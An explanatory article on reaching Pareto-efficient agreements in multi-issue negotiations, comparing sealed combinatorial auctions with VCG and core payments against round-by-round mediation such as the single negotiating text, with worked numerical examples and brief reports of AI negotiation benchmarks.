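# Mediated negotiation in rounds and sealed combinatorial auctions as ways to reach Pareto-efficient agreements

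## The problem: many linked issues and private preferences

In a multi-issue negotiation, several parties settle many questions in a single agreement. A supply contract is a typical case. The buyer and supplier have to agree on quantities, delivery dates and penalties, and the dates the supplier can accept depend on the quantities. Each side knows its own preferences but can only guess at the other's, so neither can work out alone which agreement would serve both best. Economists and computer scientists have designed procedures to solve this problem. In some, a central body collects every party's preferences and computes the best agreement in one step. In others, a mediator puts proposals and questions to the parties in rounds until no other agreement would be better for all of them.

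### Issues, contracts and utilities

An *issue* is one question the agreement must settle, such as whether to include a particular clause. A *contract* is any complete set of answers to the issues, whether or not it is signed. A party's *utility* for a contract is a number that measures how much that party values it. No deal has a utility of zero, so a party is better off walking away from a contract with negative utility.

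Take two parties, 1 and 2, who are considering three optional clauses, A, B and C. There are eight possible contracts, counting the empty one, which amounts to no deal:

| Clauses in the contract | Utility to party 1 | Utility to party 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AB | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| AC | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| BC | −1 | 3 | 2 |
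| ABC | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Each party knows only its own column of this table, so any procedure has to get the information it needs from both parties.

Issues are *interdependent* when the value of one answer depends on the answers to others. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, gave the example of a couch, whose value to a buyer depends on how well it matches the chair the buyer plans to get with it. Clause A works this way for party 2. On its own it costs party 2 two points, but in a contract that already contains B it adds two. Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, write such preferences as a polynomial in which each variable is 1 if the clause is in and 0 if it is out. In that form the two columns of the table become:

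U₁ = 3a − 2b + c + 3ab + 4ac − 2abc

U₂ = −2a + 2b + c + 4ab − 3abc

The single-letter terms give the value of each clause alone, and the products give what combinations add or subtract. Without the products, one could find the highest total by deciding each clause separately, adding up what it is worth to each party. But when combinations matter, deciding clause by clause can leave both parties worse off. If they voted on each clause separately, party 2 would block A, party 1 would block B, and only C would pass. Each party would get one point, whereas AB would have given each of them four.

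### The frontier and the highest total

One contract *dominates* another if at least one party prefers it and no party prefers the other. A contract is *Pareto-efficient* if no other contract dominates it, and the *Pareto frontier* is the set of all such contracts. In the example, AB gives both parties more than no deal, A, B, C or BC, so it dominates those five. The remaining contracts, AB, ABC and AC, form the Pareto frontier, because moving from any one of them to another helps one party and hurts the other.

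A contract on the frontier can still be unacceptable to one party. AC is efficient because no other contract gives party 1 as much as 8, but it gives party 2 −1, which is worse than no deal. *Pareto Concepts* (2019), a University of Chicago lecture handout, makes the general point that moving from an inefficient choice to an efficient one can leave somebody worse off.

Payments change which contracts are efficient. A *transfer* is money paid between the parties, or to or from the centre, alongside the contract. Suppose that each party's utility is its utility for the contract plus whatever money it receives, and that any payment is possible. Then only ABC is efficient, because it has the highest *total utility*, the sum of the parties' utilities. From any contract with a lower total, the parties can switch to ABC, compensate whoever loses by the switch, and still have a surplus to share.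 Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, proved that suitable payments can make a deal attractive to everyone involved exactly when the deal raises the total. In the payments their proof uses, each party pays its own gain minus an equal share of the surplus.

Moving from AB to ABC, party 1 gains 3 and party 2 loses 2. They split the surplus of 1 equally, so party 1 pays 2.5 and both end at 4.5 instead of 4. Moving from AC to ABC, party 1 loses 1 and party 2 gains 3. Party 2 pays 2, and they end at 9 and 0 instead of 8 and −1. No contract has a total above 9, so once the parties are at ABC, no further change can make one better off without making the other worse off. That holds for every division of the 9, including absurd ones such as 12 for party 1 and −3 for party 2. The University of British Columbia lecture *Quasilinear Mechanisms;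 Groves Mechanism* points out that the same reasoning applies when payments go to a centre, if the centre is counted as a party.

All of this assumes that money is available and measures what the parties care about. *Pareto Concepts* lists several reasons why compensation may never be paid: payments can be costly to collect, nobody may know who the losers are, the payments can create new inefficiencies, and the losers may lack the power to insist. A party may also be short of cash. Endriss and colleagues describe a single resource worth 4 to its holder and 7 to somebody else. The two can trade at a price of 5.5, but if they can't use money, the resource stays with its holder. That outcome is Pareto-efficient, although its total value is 3 below the maximum.

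Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, note that maximising a sum of utilities is meaningful only if the utilities are comparable, and they follow the usual practice of measuring them in dollars. Multiplying every number in party 2's column by ten leaves the frontier unchanged, because party 2 still ranks the contracts in the same order. But it changes which contract has the highest total, since AB now scores 44 and ABC only 27.

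So a claim that a procedure "reaches an efficient agreement" can mean either that the agreement is on the frontier or that it has the highest total. A contract with the highest total is always on the frontier, because any contract that dominated it would have a higher total. But a contract on the frontier may not have the highest total. For example, a procedure that always ended at AB would always reach the frontier but fall a ninth short of the available total.

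The literature uses the same words for both tests. Robu and Klein give the standard definition of Pareto efficiency but then use "Pareto-optimal" for contracts that maximise the sum of utilities. That is consistent in their model, where a price accompanies the deal, but a reader who applies the result to parties who cannot pay each other will claim too much or look for the wrong contract. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested AI buyers and sellers on 160 tasks and drew the "Pareto frontier" as the line where the two sides' shares add up to the whole surplus. Anthropic's Claude got within a small margin of that line in 21.2% of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 14.5%; newer models have since replaced both. AB, with 8 of a possible 9, would count as a miss by this measure.

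*Mind or Message?* (2026) measures how often parties agree separately from how good their agreements are. Pairs of AI agents reached agreement in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, after about six turns on average. Only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto-efficient, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value. The average loss is useful because the share of efficient agreements doesn't distinguish slightly inefficient deals from very bad ones. The loss was 19.5% when the agents disclosed their preferences honestly and 21.6% when they disclosed strategically, a difference small enough to be chance, so lying was not the main cause. Honest agents also reached poor deals, which is some reason to think that the procedure matters as well as the parties' good faith.

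### How fast the contracts multiply

With three yes-or-no issues, a party can write down its whole column in a minute. Each further issue doubles the number of possible contracts, so n issues give 2ⁿ contracts, and ten issues give 1,024. Klein and colleagues put a typical real contract at tens to hundreds of issues, and just 50 issues give about 10¹⁵ possible contracts. A party that judged one per second would need about 36 million years to judge them all.

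Structured preferences are shorter to describe. If only single clauses and pairs matter, the polynomial for 50 issues has 1,275 coefficients, which a party could conceivably report. Finding the best contract from them can still be hard, even for one party alone. As Klein and colleagues observe, interdependence gives a utility function many local peaks, so an agent faces a difficult optimisation problem in finding its own ideal contract, even before it meets the other side. Parties to a large negotiation have therefore often not fully worked out their own private preferences.

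### Items for sale and clauses in a contract

Much of the theory of these problems comes from auctions. In a *combinatorial auction*, bidders can bid on bundles of items as well as single items, so they can express that a couch and a chair are worth more to them together than separately. Negotiations over linked clauses are similar enough that results about these auctions often apply to them too, but the two differ in one important way.

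A contract clause binds every party, whereas an auctioned item goes to one bidder, and bidders usually care only about their own bundles. Clause A lowers party 2's score by two points no matter who asked for it, but if A were an auction item, party 2 would lose nothing when party 1 won it. *Limitations of randomized mechanisms for combinatorial auctions* (2011) defines both kinds of problem. In the auction, the outcome is a division of the items into separate bundles, and player i's value is vᵢ(Sᵢ), where Sᵢ is the bundle that player receives. In the shared problem, such as choosing public projects, the outcome is a single set S and player i's value is vᵢ(S). A contract is a shared problem, but its clauses can harm a party, unlike the projects in that model.

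The auction is a special case of the shared problem. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) shows how to translate an auction into a negotiation over issues. Each item becomes an issue with one possible answer per player, "this player gets it", and that answer is worth something only to that player. The translation gives no general way to turn a negotiation into an auction, so a guarantee proved for auctions may fail for contracts.

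Bidders are usually indifferent to what others win. The standard model assumes this, and *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* lists the assumption as "No Externalities". *Combinatorial Auctions with Conflict-Based Externalities* (2015) describes exceptions. An advertiser may get no value from a slot if a competitor's advertisement appears at the same time, and the holder of a radio licence suffers when a neighbour's signal interferes. Such auctions are closer to contracts because bidders also care about what others receive.

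### Three kinds of question and three designs

Whoever is looking for the agreement can learn about preferences by asking the parties. A *value query* asks for a party's utility for one contract or bundle. For example, party 2 would answer −1 for AC. A *comparison query* asks which of two contracts a party prefers. Between AB and ABC, party 1 would choose ABC and party 2 would choose AB. Comparisons are easier to answer, and they are enough to find the frontier, since dominance depends only on how each party ranks the contracts. Showing that ABC has the highest total utility requires numerical values.

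In a *demand query*, an auctioneer asks a party which bundle it would buy at stated prices. *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* (Blumrosen and Nisan, 2005) treats this query as the basic step in most auctions run in rounds. At a price of 1 per clause, party 1 would pick AC, for a net 6, and party 2 would pick AB, for a net 2. An auctioneer selling items could raise the price of A, which both want, and let the parties leave with different bundles, but the parties to a contract must accept the same bundle of clauses.

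Pricing shared decisions can also lead to poor outcomes. In *Markets for Public Decision-making*, Garg, Goel and Plaut (2018) gave agents an artificial currency with which to buy probability for their preferred answers on two-sided issues. When every agent faced the same price on an issue, the market could settle on an outcome whose total utility was lower than the best possible by a factor proportional to the number of agents. By setting a separate price for each pair of agents who disagreed on an issue, they achieved the highest product of utilities, assuming that agents reported honestly.

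The designs differ in how they use such questions. In a *direct-revelation mechanism*, each party reports its whole utility function once and a fixed rule picks the outcome; the sealed combinatorial auction is the standard example. A *mediator* is a person or program that puts proposals or questions to the parties and chooses the next one based on their answers, either revising a single draft or computing an agreement from what the answers reveal. According to Robu and Klein, the centre in a combinatorial auction asks for all the private utility information and computes the result in a single step, while a mediator needs none of it in advance and elicits preferences round by round until it finds an efficient outcome. Their description fits sealed auctions but not all auctions. Blumrosen and Nisan consider full reports practical only for very small auctions or very limited families of preferences,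 and they study auctions in which the auctioneer quotes prices, collects demands and then asks again. Hudson and Sandholm had an auctioneer ask one question at a time until it could prove which allocation was best. Auctions run in rounds are thus a third design, and they share the gradual elicitation of preferences that Robu and Klein use to distinguish mediation from auctions.

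## Collecting all preferences at once: the sealed combinatorial auction

In a sealed combinatorial auction, each party reports all its preferences at once, without seeing anyone else's report. This is a lot to ask when a mediator might reach the same agreement with a few well-chosen questions. The argument for it is based on the revelation principle, a theorem that a centre can use a single truthful report from each party to reproduce any outcome they would reach under another procedure.

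### The revelation principle

In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) explains the revelation principle using a trusted mediator to whom each party confidentially reports what it knows. A plan for turning these reports into outcomes is *incentive-compatible* if honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by lying while the others are honest. According to the principle, for any equilibrium of any procedure, however many rounds it takes, there is an incentive-compatible plan with the same outcomes. Several economists, including Myerson, found this independently around the end of the 1970s.

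Take any negotiation in rounds, and suppose that each party has a strategy, which is a rule for how to respond at every point given its preferences. The rule may include bluffing. Suppose also that each party's strategy is its best response to the others'. In the proof, the centre asks the parties for their preferences, simulates the whole negotiation using their strategies, and announces the resulting contract. If a party misreports its preferences, the centre will negotiate on its behalf as though it had different ones. The party could have negotiated that way in the original procedure, where its strategy was already its best response, so it can't gain by misreporting.

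An example from Myerson illustrates this. An object is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer, with equal chances, and each knows only their own value. A mediator asks for both values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a price halfway between them. A seller who values the object at 0 and reports this honestly sells at 10 or 50, for an expected profit of 30. By claiming 80, the same seller sells at 90 half the time, for an expected profit of 45. So the seller always claims 80, and the buyer can do no better than answer honestly. The object then sells for 90, but only if the buyer values it at 100. A centre can get the same results by ignoring the seller's report and setting the price at 90 whenever the buyer reports 100, with no sale otherwise. The seller then has no reason to lie.

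The truthful version also has the original's failures. In both, the buyer and seller miss a worthwhile trade when the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is 20, which happens a quarter of the time. But a designer can now search only among truthful plans, which have to satisfy a few inequalities, instead of considering every possible form of haggling. Myerson searched this way and found a plan that misses a worthwhile trade only one time in twelve. The plan works only if the reports are sealed. A seller with a value of 0 who learned that the buyer had reported 100 would expect about 67 from claiming 80 and only 50 from reporting honestly. Procedures that give each side hints about the other can create similar chances to gain by lying.

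Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) show in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* that the revelation principle can fail in games with several stages under sequential equilibrium, a stricter standard that requires each player's plan to make sense even at points the game should never reach. This matters most for parties who act or learn new facts along the way, and less for a negotiation over fixed preferences that ends in one contract.

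### Writing down the bids

Bidders report their preferences in a *bidding language*, a set of rules for what a bid can contain and what it means. Nisan's *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions* builds several languages from *atomic bids*, each of which names one bundle and one price. Under the OR language, the auctioneer may accept any number of a bidder's atomic bids, as long as no two include the same item. Under the XOR language, the auctioneer may accept at most one.

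OR works for bidders who would gladly win everything they bid on, but not for substitutes. Someone who offers 6 for a red shirt and 6 for a green one, but wants only one shirt, could end up with both and a bill for 12. XOR prevents this and can express any preferences, but it sometimes takes far more bids. A bidder who values each of 20 items at 1, regardless of what else it wins, needs 20 OR bids or about a million XOR bids, one for each combination. Nisan also analyses a language that adds phantom items to OR bids. If a bidder puts the same phantom item in several bids, those bids clash and only one can win. The bidder can therefore get the effect of XOR where it is needed and keep the list short by using ordinary OR bids for everything else.

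All these languages assume that an extra item never lowers the value of a bundle, so an offer for a bundle also applies to any larger bundle. An extra clause can make a contract worse for a party, so the parties need a language that allows negative numbers, such as the polynomials used for clauses A, B and C.

The usual objection to full reports is their length. A bidder for 30 items would have to price more than a billion bundles, as Nisan and Segal (2006) point out in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*. Designers of compact languages reply that real preferences have enough structure to be described much more briefly. In *Bidding Languages for Combinatorial Auctions*, Boutilier and Hoos let bidders write their bids as logical formulae. *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice* (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2022) gives the example of a haulier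 whose one-sentence bid covers dozens of bundles: up to ten vehicles on one route and twenty on another, at $5,000 each, with at most fifteen in total and roughly balanced numbers on the two routes.

Practical experience supports the reply. Sandholm, in *Expressiveness in Mechanisms and its Relation to Efficiency*, draws on more than 500 auctions that the company CombineNet ran for large firms choosing suppliers. Plain package bids proved too crude to be usable, so suppliers relied on conditional discounts, discount schedules and statements of what drives their costs. The food company Mars had a similar experience in its multi-round procurement auctions. Fewer than 5% of bids were for packages, while more than 80% used discount schedules and similar devices when Mars allowed them, according to *Online Appendix B* of Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg (2024), a catalogue of auctions in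 use. But someone first has to find a language that fits the preferences, and preferences with no pattern take just as long to describe in any language.

### Choosing the winners

Once the bids are in, the auctioneer looks for the combination with the highest total. Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm, in *The Winner Determination Problem*, write this as an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Let xᵢ(S) be 1 if bidder i receives bundle S and 0 otherwise. The auctioneer then has to

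maximise Σ vᵢ(S) xᵢ(S), summed over all bidders i and bundles S,

while giving no item to more than one bidder and no bidder more than one bundle. Checking every set of bids is practical only up to about 30 bids, because each further bid doubles the number of sets.

The problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Lehmann and colleagues prove this by turning a known hard problem into an auction. The known problem is to find the largest group of points in a network with no line between any two of them. In the auction, each point becomes a bidder and each line becomes an item, and each bidder offers 1 for the bundle of all the lines that touch its point. Bidders whose points are connected want the same item, so they can't both win. The auctioneer can therefore raise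 a total of k only by finding k unconnected points. The auction problem stays hard even if every bid is for 1 and no bundle has more than three items, or more than two under XOR.

A centre choosing a contract faces the same difficulty, even though it has no items to divide. Suppose the parties together gain 1 from each clause and lose 2 for each pair of clauses that conflict. The best contract is then the largest set of clauses without a conflict, and finding it is the same as solving the network problem.

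People who build solvers reply that NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and that real auctions are usually easier. *Algorithm for optimal winner determination in combinatorial auctions* (Sandholm, 2002) presents a search method that finds the best allocation without checking every possibility. According to UBC's lecture slides *Combinatorial Auctions*, heuristic methods work well in practice with many hundreds of goods and thousands of bids. Nisan suggests first solving an easier version in which bidders can win fractions of bundles. If the solution contains only whole bundles, it is optimal, and each item can have its own price. If not, the auctioneer can search further or settle for a good approximation.

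An approximation may be fine for a buyer who pays what the winning suppliers asked. It is riskier when the payments are supposed to make honesty worthwhile. Nisan notes that the standard payments guarantee this only if the allocation is optimal. They also require more computation, because the auctioneer has to solve the problem once with all bidders and then again for each bidder, with that bidder left out.

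### Payments that make honesty the best policy

If winners pay what they bid, they have a reason to bid less than their true values. *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) payments remove that reason. Each party pays for the loss that its participation causes the others. If x* is the contract with the highest reported total, party i pays

pᵢ = max Σ vⱼ(x) − Σ vⱼ(x*),

where both sums run over every party j except i, and the maximum is over all contracts x. The first term is the most the others could have if the centre ignored party i's preferences, and the second is what they have at the chosen contract.

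With honest reports on clauses A, B and C, the centre picks ABC, which is worth 7 to party 1 and 2 to party 2, for a total of 9. Without party 1, the centre would pick AB, which is worth 4 to party 2, so party 1 pays the difference of 2. Without party 2, it would pick AC, which is worth 8 to party 1, so party 2 pays 1. After these payments, party 1 ends up with 5 and party 2 with 1.

Party 2 would rather have AB, which gives it 4 before payments. Suppose it claims AB is worth 10. AB now has a reported total of 14, so the centre chooses it. Party 1 gets 4 instead of the 8 it could have had, so party 2 pays 4 and is left with 0, which is 1 less than it got by being honest.

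| Contract chosen | True value to party 2 | Party 2 pays | Party 2 nets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABC | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AB | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| AC | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Every other contract would leave party 2 with −6 or less. Party 2's net amount is always the true total minus 8, and party 2 cannot change the 8, because it depends only on party 1's report. Party 2 therefore does best when the centre maximises the true total, which the centre does if party 2 reports honestly.

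The argument also works if party 1 lies. Party 2 then wants the centre to maximise party 2's true utility plus whatever utility party 1 reported, and honesty again achieves this. Honesty is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is at least as good as any other report, whatever the others do. This is a stronger guarantee than the equilibrium in the revelation principle, where honesty only has to be at least as good as lying if the others are honest too. Ausubel and Milgrom point out in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that, in practice, bidders therefore have no reason to spend money finding out their rivals' values or plans.

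In the example, inducing honesty leaves the two parties jointly worse off. The centre collects 3 of the 9 points, so they keep 6, whereas they would have kept 8 by signing AB with no payments. The outcome is efficient only if someone benefits from the money the centre receives. An auctioneer can't easily fix this by adjusting the rule. Ausubel and Milgrom explain that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only direct-revelation mechanism in which telling the truth is always a dominant strategy, the outcome is always efficient and losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything.

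### Low revenue, collusion and core-selecting payments

Ausubel and Milgrom admire the theory but argue that its weaknesses are often decisive in practice. They imagine a sale of two radio licences in which bidder 1 will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence, while bidders 2 and 3 will each pay $2 billion for one licence. The auctioneer gives one each to bidders 2 and 3. Without bidder 2, the others could still get $2 billion of value, which is what bidder 3 gets anyway, so bidder 2 pays nothing. By the same reasoning, bidder 3 pays nothing, and the seller receives no money for either licence. If bidder 3 had not bid, the seller would have received $2 billion.

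Losing bidders can exploit this. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 value a licence at only $0.5 billion each, so bidder 1 should win. If they both bid $2 billion anyway, they each win a licence for nothing. One company can do the same if it can register under two names.

These problems cannot occur if every bidder treats the items as substitutes. For example, if bidder 1 would pay $1 billion for either licence alone, the seller gets $2 billion. But a single bidder with other preferences can bring all the problems back for some values of the remaining bids. The problems therefore appear in the sales where package bidding is most useful, which are those where items are worth more together.

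The main reply is to raise the payments until they are in the *core*, which means that no group of bidders could offer the seller a better deal. The free licences fail this test because bidder 1 would have paid something for them. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) presents an auction in rounds that ends in the core, at the lowest revenue the core allows, if bidders bid straightforwardly. A sealed auction can also use core prices, usually those closest to the VCG payments. In the licence example, bidders 2 and 3 would then pay $1 billion each, which together matches bidder 1's $2 billion.

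With this repair, truthful bidding is no longer the best strategy. If bidder 2 bids $1 billion instead of $2 billion while bidder 3 stays honest, bidder 2 still wins, but its payment falls to $0.5 billion and bidder 3 pays the difference. If both bid $0.9 billion each, they lose to bidder 1, even though together they value the licences more. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues cite a general proof that no auction can have both truthful bidding and core outcomes when the VCG outcome lies outside the core.

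The revenue objection is weaker for a negotiation, because the parties are not trying to raise money for the centre and they keep more when it collects less. Collusion is still a problem. If parties 1 and 2 both claim that ABC is worth 100, neither appears to impose any loss on the other, so both pay nothing and keep their full 7 and 2. The lie does no harm here because ABC was the right contract anyway. But in a negotiation with three parties, two of them could tell the same lie to secure a contract that harms the third, without paying anything.

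### Sealed auctions in use

Chile has used sealed package auctions to buy school meals since 1997. The government divides the country into about 100 areas and auctions three-year contracts for roughly a third of them each year. Suppliers submit XOR bids for groups of areas, and the government uses integer programming to find the cheapest acceptable combination, subject to limits on how much any one supplier can win. Electronic bidding in 2004 raised the number of bids from 43,000 to 190,000, which is good evidence that a large auction can work even when the optimisation problem is hard. In their 2024 appendix, Palacios-Huerta and colleagues report that the government spends about $500 million a year on meals for around 2.5 million children, and that the auctions save about 20%, or $100 million a year. Their 2022 draft puts the saving at only $40 million a year, so its size is uncertain.

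London's transport authority also bought bus services this way, in auctions covering routes worth about $900 million a year. In auctions of seven or more routes, most bidders made at least one package bid, priced 5–8% below the total of their bids for the separate routes. France raised about €3.6 billion from two sealed spectrum auctions in 2011, but in Nigeria's 2002 spectrum auction, five of the 25 winners defaulted. When Denmark bought snow removal in 2013, only five of 103 suppliers made package bids.

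In all these auctions, and in every public-sector purchasing auction in the survey, the winners paid or received what they had bid. These auctions show that a centre can collect package bids and compute an allocation in one step on a large scale. But the bids were not the truthful reports the theory describes, because a supplier that expects to be paid its asking price has a reason to ask for more than its costs. Sealed spectrum sales in Ireland and Portugal used core-selecting payments, but each raised only a few million dollars. The main users of VCG payments are advertising platforms. Facebook adopted them in 2010, and Google adopted them in 2012 for adverts on other websites.

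Sandholm reports larger sums: more than $40 billion in purchases and over $5 billion in savings. But Palacios-Huerta and colleagues class those auctions as mostly multi-round, so they are better evidence for detailed bids and strong solvers than for collecting all preferences at once.

### What the revelation principle leaves out

The proof of the revelation principle assumes that reporting preferences takes no effort. The centre collects complete preferences and simulates the negotiation, including any rounds in which the parties would have said little. The outcome is the same, but the two procedures may require very different amounts of communication. Nisan and Segal note that an agent need not evaluate an option that earlier messages have ruled out. Requiring full reports removes this advantage, although for unrestricted preferences over many items, even the best procedure in rounds can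 require an enormous amount of communication.

In the three-clause example, the two parties report fourteen numbers in total, one from each party for every possible contract. The outcome and the payments depend on only four of these, which are each party's values for ABC and for its own favourite contract. For the other ten, the centre only needs to know that they are too low to change the result. Party 2 still has to work out exactly how much it dislikes a contract containing only clause A, even though nobody would ever propose it.

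Working out such numbers may be a bigger burden than sending them. Nisan's model assumes that each bidder knows its valuation or can determine it. For a company, valuing one contract might mean designing a delivery schedule or getting quotes from subcontractors. In a negotiation in rounds, it can limit this work to the contracts that come up. In a one-step report, it has to value all of them in advance, or guess. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues describe this problem in auctions for truck transport, which attracted fewer package bids than their organisers had hoped. Hauliers found it difficult and slow to prepare a good set of package bids, and those bids rarely won.

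A centre that asks selectively can sometimes come close to the result of full reporting. Hwang (2026), in *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets*, simulated large investors trading whole portfolios, using data from the American, Korean, Japanese and German stock markets. The simulated platform began with demand queries and then used value queries on the most promising packages. With a limited number of queries, it achieved 88% of the total utility that a centre with full information could reach. Either type of query alone achieved only about half.

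## Mediators that revise a single draft

Some mediators write a draft contract, collect the parties' reactions, revise the draft and ask again. The parties need to do little more than say what they think of the current draft, which they can usually do even if they cannot assign a numerical value to every possible contract.

### The single negotiating text

Mediators call this the *single negotiating text*, or the one-text method. Howard Raiffa, an American decision theorist, described it in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982). As Klein and colleagues summarise it, the mediator proposes a contract, the parties criticise it, and the mediator uses their criticisms to write a better one. The mediator repeats this until the draft gives each party at least its *reservation value*, the lowest utility it would accept. In ordinary haggling, by contrast, each side starts from its own ideal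 contract and concedes as slowly as it can. When the issues are interdependent, haggling can miss contracts that both sides would prefer, because those contracts may not resemble either side's ideal.

The best-known use of the method was at Camp David in September 1978, where US President Jimmy Carter mediated between Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, credits the method to Fisher, a Harvard law professor, and the peace between the two countries to Carter's use of it. Carter later told the Academy of Achievement that Sadat and Begin did not see each other for the last ten of the thirteen days because every meeting between them set the talks back, so he went from one to the other. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit, a group of American experts kept in touch with both delegations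 and drafted wording to bridge their differences. The US ambassador to Israel kept a file of the successive drafts, many with handwritten notes. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations* reproduces one of Carter's own drafts, on the Sinai peninsula, with his crossings-out. It first had Israeli forces withdrawing behind a line across the peninsula between six and nine months after the treaty, and Carter changed the six to three.

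It is hard to say how much of the agreement came from the drafting method. The official record has no minutes for many of the meetings, and Carter, whose memoir describes his role as "mediator and active negotiator", was more than a neutral draftsman.

The method is also older than Camp David. In April 1975, the United Nations conference on the law of the sea asked the chairmen of its three committees to write an "informal single negotiating text". Lake writes in *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference* that the delegates turned to this after six weeks of deadlock. Lake doubted that the session had much improved the chances of a convention, but the delegates did leave with a draft.

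Raiffa, in *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation*, recalls a still earlier case. Twelve countries from both sides of the Cold War were negotiating the charter of a research institute, which they founded in 1972. Several rival proposals were in circulation and the process was confusing, so the delegates asked Sir Solly Zuckerman to mediate. Zuckerman combined the proposals into one working charter with many points left open. The negotiators then adjusted these points towards their own preferences until everyone could accept the result. Only the institute's location needed a vote. The countries had also agreed that no point was settled until all of them were, so a country could concede one point without being bound by it if the rest went badly.

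Some of the agreement in that case came from vague wording, which Raiffa calls "creative obfuscation". The delegates could not agree on what an "advanced" society was, so they wrote "modern" instead, although nobody could define that word either. When a French legal expert asked what "modern" meant, the question delayed the charter by three months. Human negotiators can finish a text by using vague wording that leaves a disagreement unresolved. The formal methods that grew out of the single text don't allow this, because they only use contracts that specify a definite outcome for every issue.

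Raiffa describes the charter as a compromise that each country preferred to no agreement. The single-text procedure can stop once a draft meets this low standard. In the example with clauses A, B and C, a draft containing only C meets it, although both parties would be better off with AB. A mediator who wants an efficient contract needs a way to find further improvements and to recognise when none are left.

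### Steps in a direction that suits everyone

*How to Select Fair Improving Directions in a Negotiation Model* (Ehtamo, Verkama and Hämäläinen, 1999) presents such a method for two parties, and *Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations* (Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen, 2001) extends it to any number of parties. Both versions cover *continuous* issues, such as prices, dates and quantities, which can take any value within a range. A draft is then a point in a space with one dimension for each issue, and a revision is a step in some direction.

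The mediator repeats three steps. First, it finds the direction in which each party would most like to move from the current draft. Second, it chooses a fair compromise between those directions. Third, it finds out how far the parties are willing to go that way, and the point they reach becomes the new draft. In *An E-learning Module on Negotiation Analysis*, Ehtamo, Hämäläinen and Koskinen write that the mediator needs only comparison queries of the form "Which one of these points do you prefer, A or B?" for the first and third steps.

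A few such questions can locate a party's favourite direction quite precisely. With two issues, the mediator could show the party two drafts that differ slightly from the current one in opposite directions. If the party prefers the first, its favourite direction is on that side, which rules out half of the possible directions. Ten well-chosen questions would narrow the direction to within about a third of a degree. More issues require more questions, but the party never has to give a number.

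Barzanti and Mastroleo (2012), in *An Improved Two-Party Negotiation Over Continues Issues Method Secure Against Manipulatory Behavior*, give a compact mathematical statement of the two-party version. They also show that a party can gain by misreporting its preferences. Let x be the current draft, and let g₁ and g₂ be arrows of length 1 that point in the directions in which each party's utility rises fastest. The compromise direction is

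d = ½(g₁ + g₂),

which bisects the angle between the two arrows. Each party says how far it would like to go in that direction. If the answers are λ₁ and λ₂, the mediator takes the smaller one, λ, and the new draft is x + λd. Taking the smaller distance means that neither party has to go further than it wants.

Moving along the bisector helps both parties unless their arrows point in exactly opposite directions. If the angle between the arrows is θ, each party initially gains cos(θ/2) times as fast as it would by moving the same distance in its own favourite direction. That is 71% as fast at a right angle and 9% as fast at 170 degrees. At 180 degrees the two parties want opposite things, so the rate of gain and d are both zero and the process stops.

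Barzanti and Mastroleo work through a dispute over fishing rights, which the inventors of the method had also used. Two parties share a stock of 10 units of fish. If they catch x₁ and x₂, their utilities are

u₁ = log x₁ + 4 log(10 − x₁ − x₂)

u₂ = log x₂ + (7/3) log(10 − x₁ − x₂),

so each values its own catch and also the fish left in the water. The first draft lets them catch 5 and 4, which leaves only 1. From there, both arrows point towards smaller catches for both sides, so the parties largely agree on what to change. The process ends with catches of about 1.14 and 1.29, leaving 7.57. Party 1's utility has risen from 1.6 to 8.2 and party 2's from 1.4 to 5.0. By now party 1's arrow points along (0.35, −0.53), towards more fish for itself and less for party 2, while party 2's points along (−0.31, 0.47), which is exactly the opposite direction.

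The end point is efficient if the utilities are well behaved. In Barzanti and Mastroleo's statement, the possible contracts form a closed convex set, which means that the set includes its boundary and that any mixture of two possible contracts is also possible. The utilities must also be *differentiable*, or smooth enough for each party to have a definite favourite direction. If they are also *concave*, so that the gains from moving in any direction shrink along the way, a contract at which the two arrows are opposed is efficient. To see why, suppose that some distant contract were better for party 1 and no worse for party 2. A small step towards it would then help party 1 without hurting party 2. But when the arrows are opposed, any small step that helps one party hurts the other, so no such contract can exist. The argument fails if a utility function has several peaks, because a better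 contract may lie on the far side of a dip. Ehtamo and colleagues' own convergence result for two parties holds "under fairly general assumptions", according to the 1999 abstract.

The frontier usually contains many contracts, and the first draft influences which of them the parties reach. Ehtamo and colleagues consider this useful because the mediator can map out the frontier by starting from several different points. The draft's influence also gives power to whoever writes it. Oretskin, Teich and Wallenius tested this in two single-text mediation experiments, one in Helsinki and one in New Mexico, by building a bias into the initial text. They argue that such a bias will considerably affect the final agreement unless later steps compensate for it.

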